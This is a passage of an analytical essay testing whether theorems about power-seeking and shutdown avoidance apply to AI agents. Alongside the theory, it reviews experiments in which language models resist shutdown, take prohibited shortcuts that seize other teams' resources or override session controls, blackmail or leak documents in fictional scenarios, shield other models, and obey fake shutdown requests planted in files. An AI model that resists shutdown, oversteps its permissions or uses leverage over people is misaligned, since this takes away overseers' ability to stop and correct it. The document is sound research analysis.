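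The guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit because its criterion forbids only unlimited profit. Suppose the reasoner prices each of the first million statements of the form "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 50 cents, and prices later ones correctly. About a tenth of the statements are true, so a trader who sells one $1 share in each makes about 40 cents a share, or $400,000 in total. That profit is finite, so the reasoner can still be a logical inductor. The definition allows any finite run of bad probabilities, and therefore guarantees nothing about a model's answers by a given deadline. The particular algorithm in "Logical Induction" may do better, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe its convergence bounds as poor and the algorithm itself as "ultimately impractical". It also doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about next.

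### What the ideals are for

These ideals can define what a practical system should approximate, and their defenders mostly don't expect anyone to build them. Leike and Hutter undercut most of AIXI's claims to optimality but still allow that it may serve as a gold standard. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise want limited reasoners to match Solomonoff's predictor when given enough time to compute.

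Unlike a positive result about unlimited computation, an impossibility result that covers all programs automatically covers limited ones. For example, for any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always prints the symbol it considers less likely. The first program then does no better than guessing at any step. This applies to every trained network, because a network is a program.

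Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any computable one. Its total loss, measured in bits, exceeds a network's by at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the network. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each can take up to two gigabytes to describe, so for shorter texts the guarantee may rule nothing out. The size of the weights also matters in practical compression. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, report that the language model Chinchilla 70B could compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size. The figure is 14,008% if the weights count as part of the compressed file.

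The best defense, I would argue on the ideals' behalf, is that they expose confusions that more computing power wouldn't cure.

Suppose a model learns to predict doctors' records, and the doctors give a certain drug only after a positive blood test that the records leave out. When the model reads that a doctor gave the drug, it rightly infers that the patient is ill. If the model then makes the treatment decisions and writes "give the drug" itself, it draws the same inference from its own choice, although nobody has tested the patient. Genewein and colleagues call this a causal delusion. Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited computation, would make the same mistake, so the cause can't be a shortage of computation. In the remedy they describe, an agent treats its own actions as choices and learns only from how the world responds.

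### How close networks come

In some small settings, networks match the ideal almost exactly. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on random sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for these sources, and the largest Transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched it on sequences of 256 symbols, the training length. The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, while the Bayesian predictor works at any length.

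Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the outputs of random programs, which in the limit would teach a perfect learner Solomonoff's predictor. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Larger networks predicted better, and Transformers trained this way became slightly more accurate on unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss, so the researchers used a loose upper bound on it. All the networks beat that bound, which shows that they learned a good deal but does not show how close they came to the ideal.

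Claims about language models trained on human text are more contentious. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that ordinary training approximates the Solomonoff prior $M$. It constructs a sum over programs based on a language model and proves that the sum never exceeds $M$. But a sum over any subset of the programs in $M$ also satisfies this bound, so the bound doesn't show that the approximation is close. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general equivalence between Transformers and Solomonoff induction, and warns that Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't automatically extend to Transformers.

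*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tests the claim on 26 versions of language models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted digits produced by short programs, and the paper compares them with a simple rule that estimates each digit's probability from how often it has appeared. If a mixture gives this rule a tenth of its weight, its total log loss can never exceed the rule's by more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, the best model's loss exceeded the rule's by 4.5 bits, and the median model's exceeded it by 36.5 bits.

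The threshold of 3.32 bits is strict, because Solomonoff's own mixture would meet it only in a language where the rule took about three bits to write. Over 256 symbols, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture that gave the rule less weight would. The other models are stronger evidence against the claim, because they kept falling further behind. No mixture that gives the rule any fixed weight can keep falling behind forever, though 256 symbols is a short run.

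Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how well the ideal predictor's guarantees hold for a predictor that is only nearly optimal. Let $\eta$ be the gap, in bits, between the predictor's average training loss and the lowest possible loss. If environments are weighted by how often they occurred in training, the average extra prediction error is at most $\eta\ln 2$. In a single environment whose shortest program has $K$ bits, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta\,2^{K}$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $K=20$, the average is below 0.007, while the extra error in the single environment can be around 10,000.

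The difference comes from rare situations. If one text in a million has a particular opening, a predictor could replace its 10,000 binary predictions after that opening with coin tosses, and its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits. Attempts to shut down a working agent may be rare in a model's training text. If so, a very low average loss is little evidence that the model accurately predicts what happens during one.

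Approximation also makes the choice of programming language matter more. For the exact predictor, a ten-bit translator adds ten bits to $K$. In Li and Teng's bound for approximate predictors, the same translator can multiply $\eta$ by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Developers can limit the extra error in an important kind of situation by training on it more often. If it makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data, the extra error is at most on the order of $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the situation was before.

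Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checked and revised them. Their theorem replaces the assumption of exact optimality, which no network meets, with one that a network could meet. To apply it to the woman's model, someone would still need a value for $\eta$. Developers can measure the model's loss, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss on its training text.

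## Whether the predicted behavior appears in language models

A low average loss reveals little about how a model will respond to a shutdown attempt, but researchers can test this by staging one. Several groups have run such tests since 2025, and some models kept working after being told to stop. These results support the power-seeking theorems only if the theorems predict something that other explanations don't.

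### What the theorems would predict

If the theorems applied to a language model working as an agent, the model should avoid shutdown under many different goals, as in the fork. The share of goals that lead to avoidance should grow with the number of options that shutdown removes and, in Krakovna and Kramar's model, with the discount rate.

An experimenter could test this by writing a prompt that awards points for each outcome, including being off, and shuffling the points before each run. Over 300 runs, a model that maximized its points would shut down in exactly the runs where being off earned the most, which would be about 100 runs with two other outcomes and about 30 with nine. A model that always obeyed shutdown requests would shut down in all 300 runs in both versions.

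An experiment with a single goal can't test the prediction, because the theorems are about how many goals favor the behavior and imply nothing about any particular goal. If a model's only goal is to finish ten problems, shutting down after five is obviously worse for that goal, and no theorem is needed to show it. A model might also keep running for at least four other reasons, each of which suggests a different change to the experiment.

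| Why the model keeps running | What should make it stop more often |
|---|---|
| It compares what it could achieve on and off | Making being off worth more, or leaving it less to gain by staying on |
| It imitates people and characters in its training text | Removing whatever makes the scene resemble a threat or a death |
| Its instructions are ambiguous | Stating that the shutdown request takes priority |
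| Training has taught it to finish tasks | Asking after the task is done |
| It thinks it is in a test or a puzzle | Making the situation look like ordinary use |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, training a model to finish tasks might give it a goal that it pursues by comparing outcomes, in which case the first and fourth rows would both apply.

### The unfinished math problems

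The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, who released it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the design and results. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that fetching the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and his coauthors counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

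An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction was stated to take priority over everything else.

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar environment and varied the wording further. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. Their measure was stricter because it counted anything other than going ahead immediately as a failure to comply, even if the model only looked around first.

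| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| To do the math problems | 7% |
| Also that a shutdown notice might come and it must comply | 84% |
| Also that this takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also that a newer model will replace it and its own copy will be wiped | 100% |
| To do the math problems, with the shutdown request coming only afterwards | 100% |

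OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and were trying to do what they took to be the main job. They included the threat of replacement because it seemed the likeliest way to provoke a survival drive, if the models had one. (Thorstad describes the same condition as giving the models a reason for the shutdown, which would make compliance easier to understand.)

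The results favor ambiguous instructions and training to finish tasks as explanations, although suspicion of a test may have contributed. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning addressed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after the warning, and 89% of them included this reasoning.

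Schlatter's team at the nonprofit Palisade Research accepts that much of the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, and it didn't claim to have found a survival drive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. But the team argues that ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because models resisted more when the instruction to comply was in the developer's message, which they usually give more weight, than when it was in the user's.

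Neither experiment could distinguish the theorems' prediction from the alternatives, because the models had the same goal throughout. A prompt that gives shutdown priority over the problems changes the model's goal, and the theorems don't imply that an agent with the new goal would resist. Compliance after the last problem is also what we would expect from an agent that wanted only to solve the problems, because shutdown no longer interferes with that goal. This compliance counts against a different hypothesis, that these models have some lasting goal of their own that they would try to keep running to pursue.

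### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models in less dramatic settings, using seven tasks that a remote assistant might do, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or submitting an analysis before its machine is retired. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. Some shortcuts took another team's resources, and others overrode the controls that would end the model's session. A program judged each run by the state of the system afterwards, not by what the model wrote.

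Each task had eight versions, and each combination had three runs, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models each took it in about 17% of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The differences between versions are more useful here than the overall rate.

| Version | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy prohibits the shortcut | 4 |
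| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Policy prohibits the shortcut, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

The contrast between 17 and 1 is the clearest evidence in these studies that usefulness influences what models do, since the policy was the same in both versions. The jump from 4 to 37 fits this, although blocking the official route also changed other details of the tasks. The existential framing made no difference, which is some evidence against the idea that models act out stories about machines fighting for survival. Expressed awareness of testing doesn't explain much either. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 runs in which a model clearly suspected a test, and it took the shortcut in only one.

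The models took the shortcut in fewer than 18% of the runs in which the official route was blocked. If they had cared only about finishing the task, they would have tried it every time. Faced with the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In 74 of the 83 shortcut cases that a review of the transcripts supported, the model had tried the official route first.

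We would expect this from models that reason about means and ends but give a lot of weight to rules, and equally from models that training had rewarded for finishing tasks. The seven tasks have different goals, but each also has its own shortcut, tools and policy, and three tasks account for 73 of the 86 cases, so nobody can tell from this whether the goal made the difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the behavior doesn't by itself confirm that agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

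### Requests to stop partway through a job

In the largest experiment, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of agents working on 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They cut each recording off at ten points, inserted one of six shutdown requests and asked seven models how to continue, for a total of 63,000 trials. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

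Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

Models resist shutdown much less often when they can verify who is asking. In smaller runs on Terminal-Bench without the signature check, the resistance rate was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi K3 and 23.0% for Fable 5, which had always complied when the check was available. Some of this resistance may be sensible caution, because a model that readily obeys its owner's shutdown requests without being able to verify them will often obey a stranger's too. When the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Qwen none, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

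Doubt about the sender can't explain every case. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Across the three sets of recordings, between 12% and 26% of non-compliant responses explicitly put the task first. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behavior, but these statements fit the explanation that training has taught models to finish tasks.

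Two comparisons bear more directly on the theorems. Of the six requests, models complied most with a notice that the task had been cancelled and the changes would not be used. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply in 0.3% of these trials, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. A model whose only goal was for the task to succeed would behave this way, because it would gain nothing by continuing after a cancellation. But when a human overseer ordered the halt, models failed to comply in only 0.4% of trials, even though that order did not make the work pointless.

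The other comparison is between early and late shutdown requests. Shutdown near the start of a job usually removes more of the model's remaining options, so we might expect more resistance then. On SWE-bench, resistance instead rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, and on SWE-chat it hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since position in a recording doesn't measure how many options remain, and other things change as the job proceeds. Qwen resisted early requests on Terminal-Bench more often mainly because it found them suspicious.

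Biyani and colleagues also asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be a test. The average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which was close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. The rate of resistance on SWE-chat was between the rates on the two benchmarks, so resistance didn't consistently rise or fall as tests became easier to recognize. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and SWE-chat used different interfaces.

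### Threats, roles and stories

Rates are much higher in experiments that place models in a fictional scenario. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models managed a fictional company's email and could discover a plan to replace them and a secret that gave them leverage over the person responsible. Five models from several companies chose blackmail in roughly 80% or more of their 100 runs each. Either a threat to the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's direction was enough to produce misbehavior. Lawfare describes a version with a conflict but no threat, in which all 16 models were willing to leak documents even after the researchers assured them that refusing would not get them replaced.

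Some models misbehave without any threat of shutdown, which self-preservation can't explain. This suggests that models sometimes pursue a goal in their instructions against their employer's wishes. In the blackmail scenario, however, models still misbehaved when researchers removed the assigned goal. Those models may have been acting on some goal from training, or continuing the scenario as a story with a fairly predictable next event.

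*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that because models from different companies behaved alike, the results can't be an accident of one company's training. That is fair, but the companies train their models on much of the same text, and imitating that text would also make the models behave alike. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers saw models act to keep other models from being shut down. Imitation is a natural explanation here too, and the researchers suggested that the models may have picked up the human instinct to protect others. An optimal agent would protect another model only if doing so served its own goal.

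*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used a test with little narrative. Each of 23 models decided whether a company should replace a deployed system with a candidate that scored slightly better on average. The models decided 1,000 such cases twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate. A case counted as biased if the model recommended keeping the deployed system when it played that system and replacing it when it played the candidate. The share of biased cases ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and was above 40% for 13 of the models.

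This design keeps the facts fixed and changes only whose side the model is on, so ambiguous data is a poor explanation for the reversals. But the reversals don't support the theorems either, because an agent that wanted the company to have the best system would accept the better candidate in both roles. More reasoning also made the models less biased. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. A bias that came from careful planning should persist when the model plans more. Many of the models were probably arguing for whichever side the prompt had assigned them, as people do.

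Both usefulness and association can influence a language model's behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a model in a grid where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The model handled those tasks reliably, but when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key still influenced its route. A model could likewise act to stay on partly because staying on is useful and partly because survival and goals often occur together in text. To separate these causes, an experiment needs a version in which survival is useless.

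### Whether anyone varied the goal or the options

None of these studies shuffles a model's goals while holding everything else fixed, and none counts the outcomes that shutdown removes. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which studies whether models have preferences about their own treatment, comes closest to counting those outcomes. Eight models played a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points, but picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, at one of eleven levels of severity. The study collected 50 answers at each level and compared games in their final round with games that had more rounds to come.

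In the final round, a model that maximizes only points should pick 3, because shutdown can't reduce its score. If five rounds remain, each offers the same choice, and shutdown ends the game, then picking 3 immediately earns 3 points, while picking 2 four times and then 3 earns 11. A planner should therefore avoid shutdown more when more rounds remain, which is close to what the theorems predict about options. Mikaelson and colleagues found patterns that they call paradoxical and inconsistent with pure strategic optimization. In 26 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty, they detected no trade-off between points and penalties. The models gave one-digit answers about hypothetical penalties, so the results don't show how the same models would act as agents.

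*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its training. Each version received the same 76 prompts, which covered themes such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior. A second model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. The share that did was 25.0% after training on examples, 38.2% after training on preferences, and 46.1% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It had fallen to 11.8% by the end of that reinforcement learning.

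Turner and Tadepalli had guessed that resistance to shutdown would grow as training improved. Consistent with this, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback, as reported in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026). The OLMo results are evidence against any simple upward trend, but they concern what one small model wrote, and a different judge disagreed with 45% of the verdicts at the peak. The 76 prompts contain many different goals, but each also has its own scenario, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the goal any better than the seven office tasks could.

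### What observed avoidance is evidence for

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. He doubts that this shows they would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all about the experiment with the math problems: the task involved no serious harm, the experiment was a single study of a single task, the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came mostly from one model, and DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated the resistance in the models it tested.

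The later experiments weaken some of this. *ShutdownMod* covers 150 tasks and sessions, and several models kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. But its low rates of noncompliance support Thorstad's broader point that clear and verifiable requests usually work. His remark about harm still applies to all the shutdown experiments here, because none shows what a model does when it understands that continuing would be disastrous.

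A researcher who thinks the evidence supports a broader conclusion replied to Rajamanoharan and Nanda that the models might still have reasoned instrumentally when given their instructions. They might have recognized that staying on would help but given the instruction more weight. The researcher added that developers can forbid shutdown avoidance in a prompt but can't list every other harmful action that might help with a task, and that training on longer tasks should make models better at finding such actions. Nanda answered that a model that adopts whatever goal is in its prompt is very different from one whose own goal persists between conversations. The researcher thought the risk was much the same, because a model could conclude in each new conversation that staying on was useful.

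The critic is right that the theorems don't need a lasting goal. If a model adopts the goal in its prompt, the prompt acts as the parameter in Turner and Tadepalli's definition of retargetability, and different prompts could lead the model to use the same means. But the people who write prompts can include a rule about shutdown. The disagreement is then about how reliably models follow such rules under pressure, which experiments can measure but the permutation count can't settle.

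The evidence for the theorems' mechanism is weak because other explanations predict nearly the same results. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model compares outcomes as the theorems require or that it merely has a habit of finishing tasks. If resistance in the math experiment has a probability of 90% under the first hypothesis and 80% under the second, observing it raises the probability of the first only from 50% to 53%. The shuffled points might provide a result with probabilities of 90% and 5%, which would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 95%.

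The woman with the language model should worry about resistance whatever its cause. If her model ignores a verified order because it has nearly finished a task that is damaging her company's systems, the damage is as bad as if the model had been maximizing a reward function. The cause matters when she chooses a remedy. Clearer instructions or a signature check may fix a misunderstanding, but would do less about a goal the model pursues in spite of them.

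If her model always complied, the theorems would still be valid, because the model might not meet all of their assumptions or might have one of the minority of goals that favor shutdown. Thorstad points out that a request also changes the situation. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a model might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The fork leaves out this possibility because it contains no one who could ask.

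Perfect compliance in a test does not show that a model would always comply. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but even if the runs were independent, that would be compatible with a true shortcut rate of up to about 1.8%. *ShutdownMod* tests only goals that appear in the prompt or recording, so a model with a harmful goal from training might act differently. The test also begins when the request arrives, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would still pass every trial.

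## How a modelling assumption can be checked, and whether AI can do the checking

A shutdown test shows what a model does, but not whether the model meets a theorem's assumptions. To check the assumptions, researchers can measure the assumed property or replace it with a condition on how well the agent performs. They can also prove a version of the theorem that allows for error, or find a prediction that rival explanations don't share and record it before the experiment. The best worked examples come from other parts of reinforcement learning theory, but theorists could apply the same methods to power-seeking.

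### Measuring a property in 155 environments

In the worst case, reinforcement learning is impractically slow. If an agent has $A$ actions and an episode lasts $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ sequences of actions, and perhaps only one earns a reward. An agent that knows nothing in advance may have to try about half of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, that would take about $10^{25}$ steps. Yet DQN and PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, both solve this part of the game in under 1.5 million steps.

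The worst-case theorem is valid, but most games are easier than the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property that separates easy environments from hard ones. They took 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games and 33 small grid puzzles, and limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. A program then listed every state, transition and reward in each environment, with tens of millions of states in some cases. This let them compute the optimal policy exactly, along with the quantities in the theorems. They also trained PPO and DQN for five million steps in every environment.

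In 104 of the 155 environments, the best next action was the same whether the agent would act randomly or optimally afterwards. PPO usually succeeded in those environments and usually failed in the others.

| Is the best action before random play also optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

An environment without the property is easy to construct. Suppose a robot can take a guaranteed reward of 2 or step onto a bridge. On the bridge it must choose between two actions three times in a row. It gets a reward of 10 if all three choices are correct and nothing otherwise. If the robot will act at random on the bridge, stepping onto it is worth $10/8=1.25$, so the robot takes the 2. If it plans the first choice on the bridge and acts at random after that, stepping onto the bridge is worth 2.5, so the robot correctly does so.

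Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of difficulty, the effective horizon:

$$H=\min_k\,\big(k+\log_A m_k\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of actions the agent plans before random play takes over, and $m_k$ is the number of random trials it then needs to estimate each plan's value well enough. A simple algorithm that plans this way needs about $T^2A^H$ steps. For the 50 steps of Freeway, $H$ is at most 10.2, which gives about 180 million steps. This estimate is still over a hundred times too high, but it is much closer than $10^{25}$.

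The table compares this measure with four others from the literature, and with simply using DQN's training time to predict PPO's.

| Measure of difficulty | Rank correlation with PPO's training time | Correct predictions of whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 63% |
| Steps needed with systematic exploration | 0.26 | 67% |
| Steps needed to try everything at random | 0.35 | 72% |
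| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% |
| DQN's actual training time | 0.77 | 85% |

PPO succeeded in 61% of the environments, so always predicting success would be nearly as accurate as using the worst-case theorem. The measures' accuracy percentages are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoff for each measure that worked best on these same environments.

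Later studies partly supported the result. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the environments random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of them, choosing each action as if all later actions would be random still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. They also wrote an algorithm that relies on this property and plans at most five actions ahead. It solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and solved none that both PPO and DQN failed to solve.

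Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on the same games in two forms, one showing it pictures and the other giving it a list of numbers that described the state. They then tried to predict its performance from the effective horizon, two similar measures and the type of game. These predictors explained 60% of the variation in performance when the network received numbers, 30% when it received pictures, and only 9% when the researchers fitted one model to both. The effective horizon is a property of the environment, so it can't reflect how hard the pictures are for a network to interpret. The study covered only four families of games, but any theorem whose assumptions mention states and not the network's input could have the same limitation.

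These experiments are also relevant to the power-seeking theorems' assumption that agents are optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the original 155 environments and DQN in 117, which is more often than one might expect from Turner and colleagues' caution about learned policies. But Laidlaw and colleagues counted a policy as optimal if it earned the highest possible return from the starting state. In a game without randomness, one correct sequence of actions is enough for that, and the policy could do anything in states it never reaches. A theorem about a new situation, such as a first shutdown request, applies only if the agent also chooses well in that situation.

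The tables of states would also help with the simulator test of retargetability, in which researchers permute the rewards and retrain. A program could search the tables for the exact copies that the theorems require.

### Assuming only good performance

The woman can at least observe how often her language model succeeds at tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem whose main assumption is about success rates. Let $\psi$ be a goal made up of at most $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy $\pi$ must satisfy

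$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi')$$

for every goal of this kind. In other words, its chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences or plans ahead, and it makes no assumption about how anyone trained it.

The conclusion is that the agent's choices contain an approximate model of its environment. If an action in some state leads to a particular next state with probability $p$, someone who sees only which actions the agent picks for different goals can estimate $p$ with an error of at most

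$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of attempts. The robot is told to press one of two buttons and then try the door ten times. It succeeds if it presses the left button and the door opens at most $r$ times, or if it presses the right button and the door opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, the right button is better, with a 65% chance of success. When $r$ is 7, the left button is better, with a 62% chance. A good robot therefore switches from the right button to the left when $r$ reaches 7, so researchers can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without examining the network or asking the robot anything.

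How much of this could the woman test on her own model?

| Assumption | Could she test it? |
|---|---|
| The agent's success rate is high | Yes, by giving it tasks and counting |
| It is close to the best possible rate | In a simulator, but on live servers she may not know the best possible rate |
| This holds for every goal up to a given length | Not for all of them, but the proof uses only a small set |
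| The agent sees the whole state | She can check, and it is probably false |
| The agent never chooses at random | She can check, and it is false if the model samples its answers |
| Every state is reachable from every other | She can look for irreversible events |

The theorem doesn't apply to the fork, because an off state that the agent can never leave violates the last assumption. It might apply to the woman's servers if her company can restart the model after a shutdown. That possibility is a reason to describe shutdown differently from how Turner and colleagues do.

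Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that broke the main assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions and trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals, improving at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests good average performance may be enough, though a single small environment is limited evidence.

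The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are good only at immediate goals. An agent that picks the better of two doors behaves the same way whether their chances of opening are 70% and 40% or 90% and 10%, and Richens and colleagues proved that no useful limits on the probabilities can be derived from such agents' choices. Even for agents with longer goals, the theorem shows only that their choices contain this information, not that they use it to plan.

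Good performance on long tasks would be evidence that the behavior of the woman's model reflects how her servers respond to its actions. The shutdown theorem requires something like this, because an agent can't compare its options without some idea of where they lead. But a model could predict exactly what would happen if it kept running and still have no preference for continuing to run.

### When approximately true is good enough

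Richens and colleagues' condition can also take the place of exact optimality in the fork. Suppose the agent is patient and the rewards for being off, for A and for B are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An optimal agent carries on two-thirds of the time. Now assume only that the agent gets at least $1-\delta$ of the best available reward, and suppose that it shuts down whenever this condition lets it. It carries on only when the reward for being off is less than $1-\delta$ times the better of A and B. The better of the two averages 2/3, so

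$$P(\text{carry on})=\tfrac23(1-\delta).$$

An agent within 10% of optimal therefore carries on at least 60% of the time, and any agent with a shortfall below 25% carries on more than half the time. With nine other outcomes instead of two, the formula becomes $\tfrac{9}{10}(1-\delta)$, and the threshold rises to about 44%. In this version of the fork, the assumption of optimality could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

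The result is much more fragile if we permute fixed rewards, as the 2021 theorems do. Let the rewards be 100, 99 and 98. Every outcome is within 2% of the best, so an agent within 2% of optimal could shut down in all six orders. For any margin of error, however small, some set of rewards is close enough together to allow this. The claim about every set of rewards therefore fails if optimality is weakened even slightly, unless we add an assumption about how far apart the rewards are or how the agent chooses between nearly equal options. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem makes the second kind of assumption by requiring the agent to be retargetable, which rules out an agent that always favors shutdown in close cases. Developers might even want an agent that favors shutdown in this way, since it would shut down more often while giving up very little reward.

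Randomness can make a conclusion fail suddenly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the world-model theorem to agents that choose at random. Suppose the robot with the stiff door ignores $r$ and tosses a coin to decide which button to press. Exactly one of the two bets will succeed, so the robot succeeds half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best possible robot. It meets the condition for these bets with $\delta=1/2$, but its choices contain no information about the door.

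If $\delta$ is less than 1/2, Cifuentes's bound on the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta},$$

where $n$ is now the number of attempts in the bet. For 1,000 attempts and a door that opens half the time, this gives:

| Shortfall $\delta$ | Largest possible error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.022 |
| 0.40 | 0.032 |
| 0.49 | 0.048 |
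| 0.50 | no guarantee |

An agent that never chooses at random has no such threshold. For any $\delta$ below 1, the error in Richens and colleagues' bound shrinks toward zero as the goals get longer. Someone who checked only the success rate could miss this difference. Language models usually sample their answers at random.

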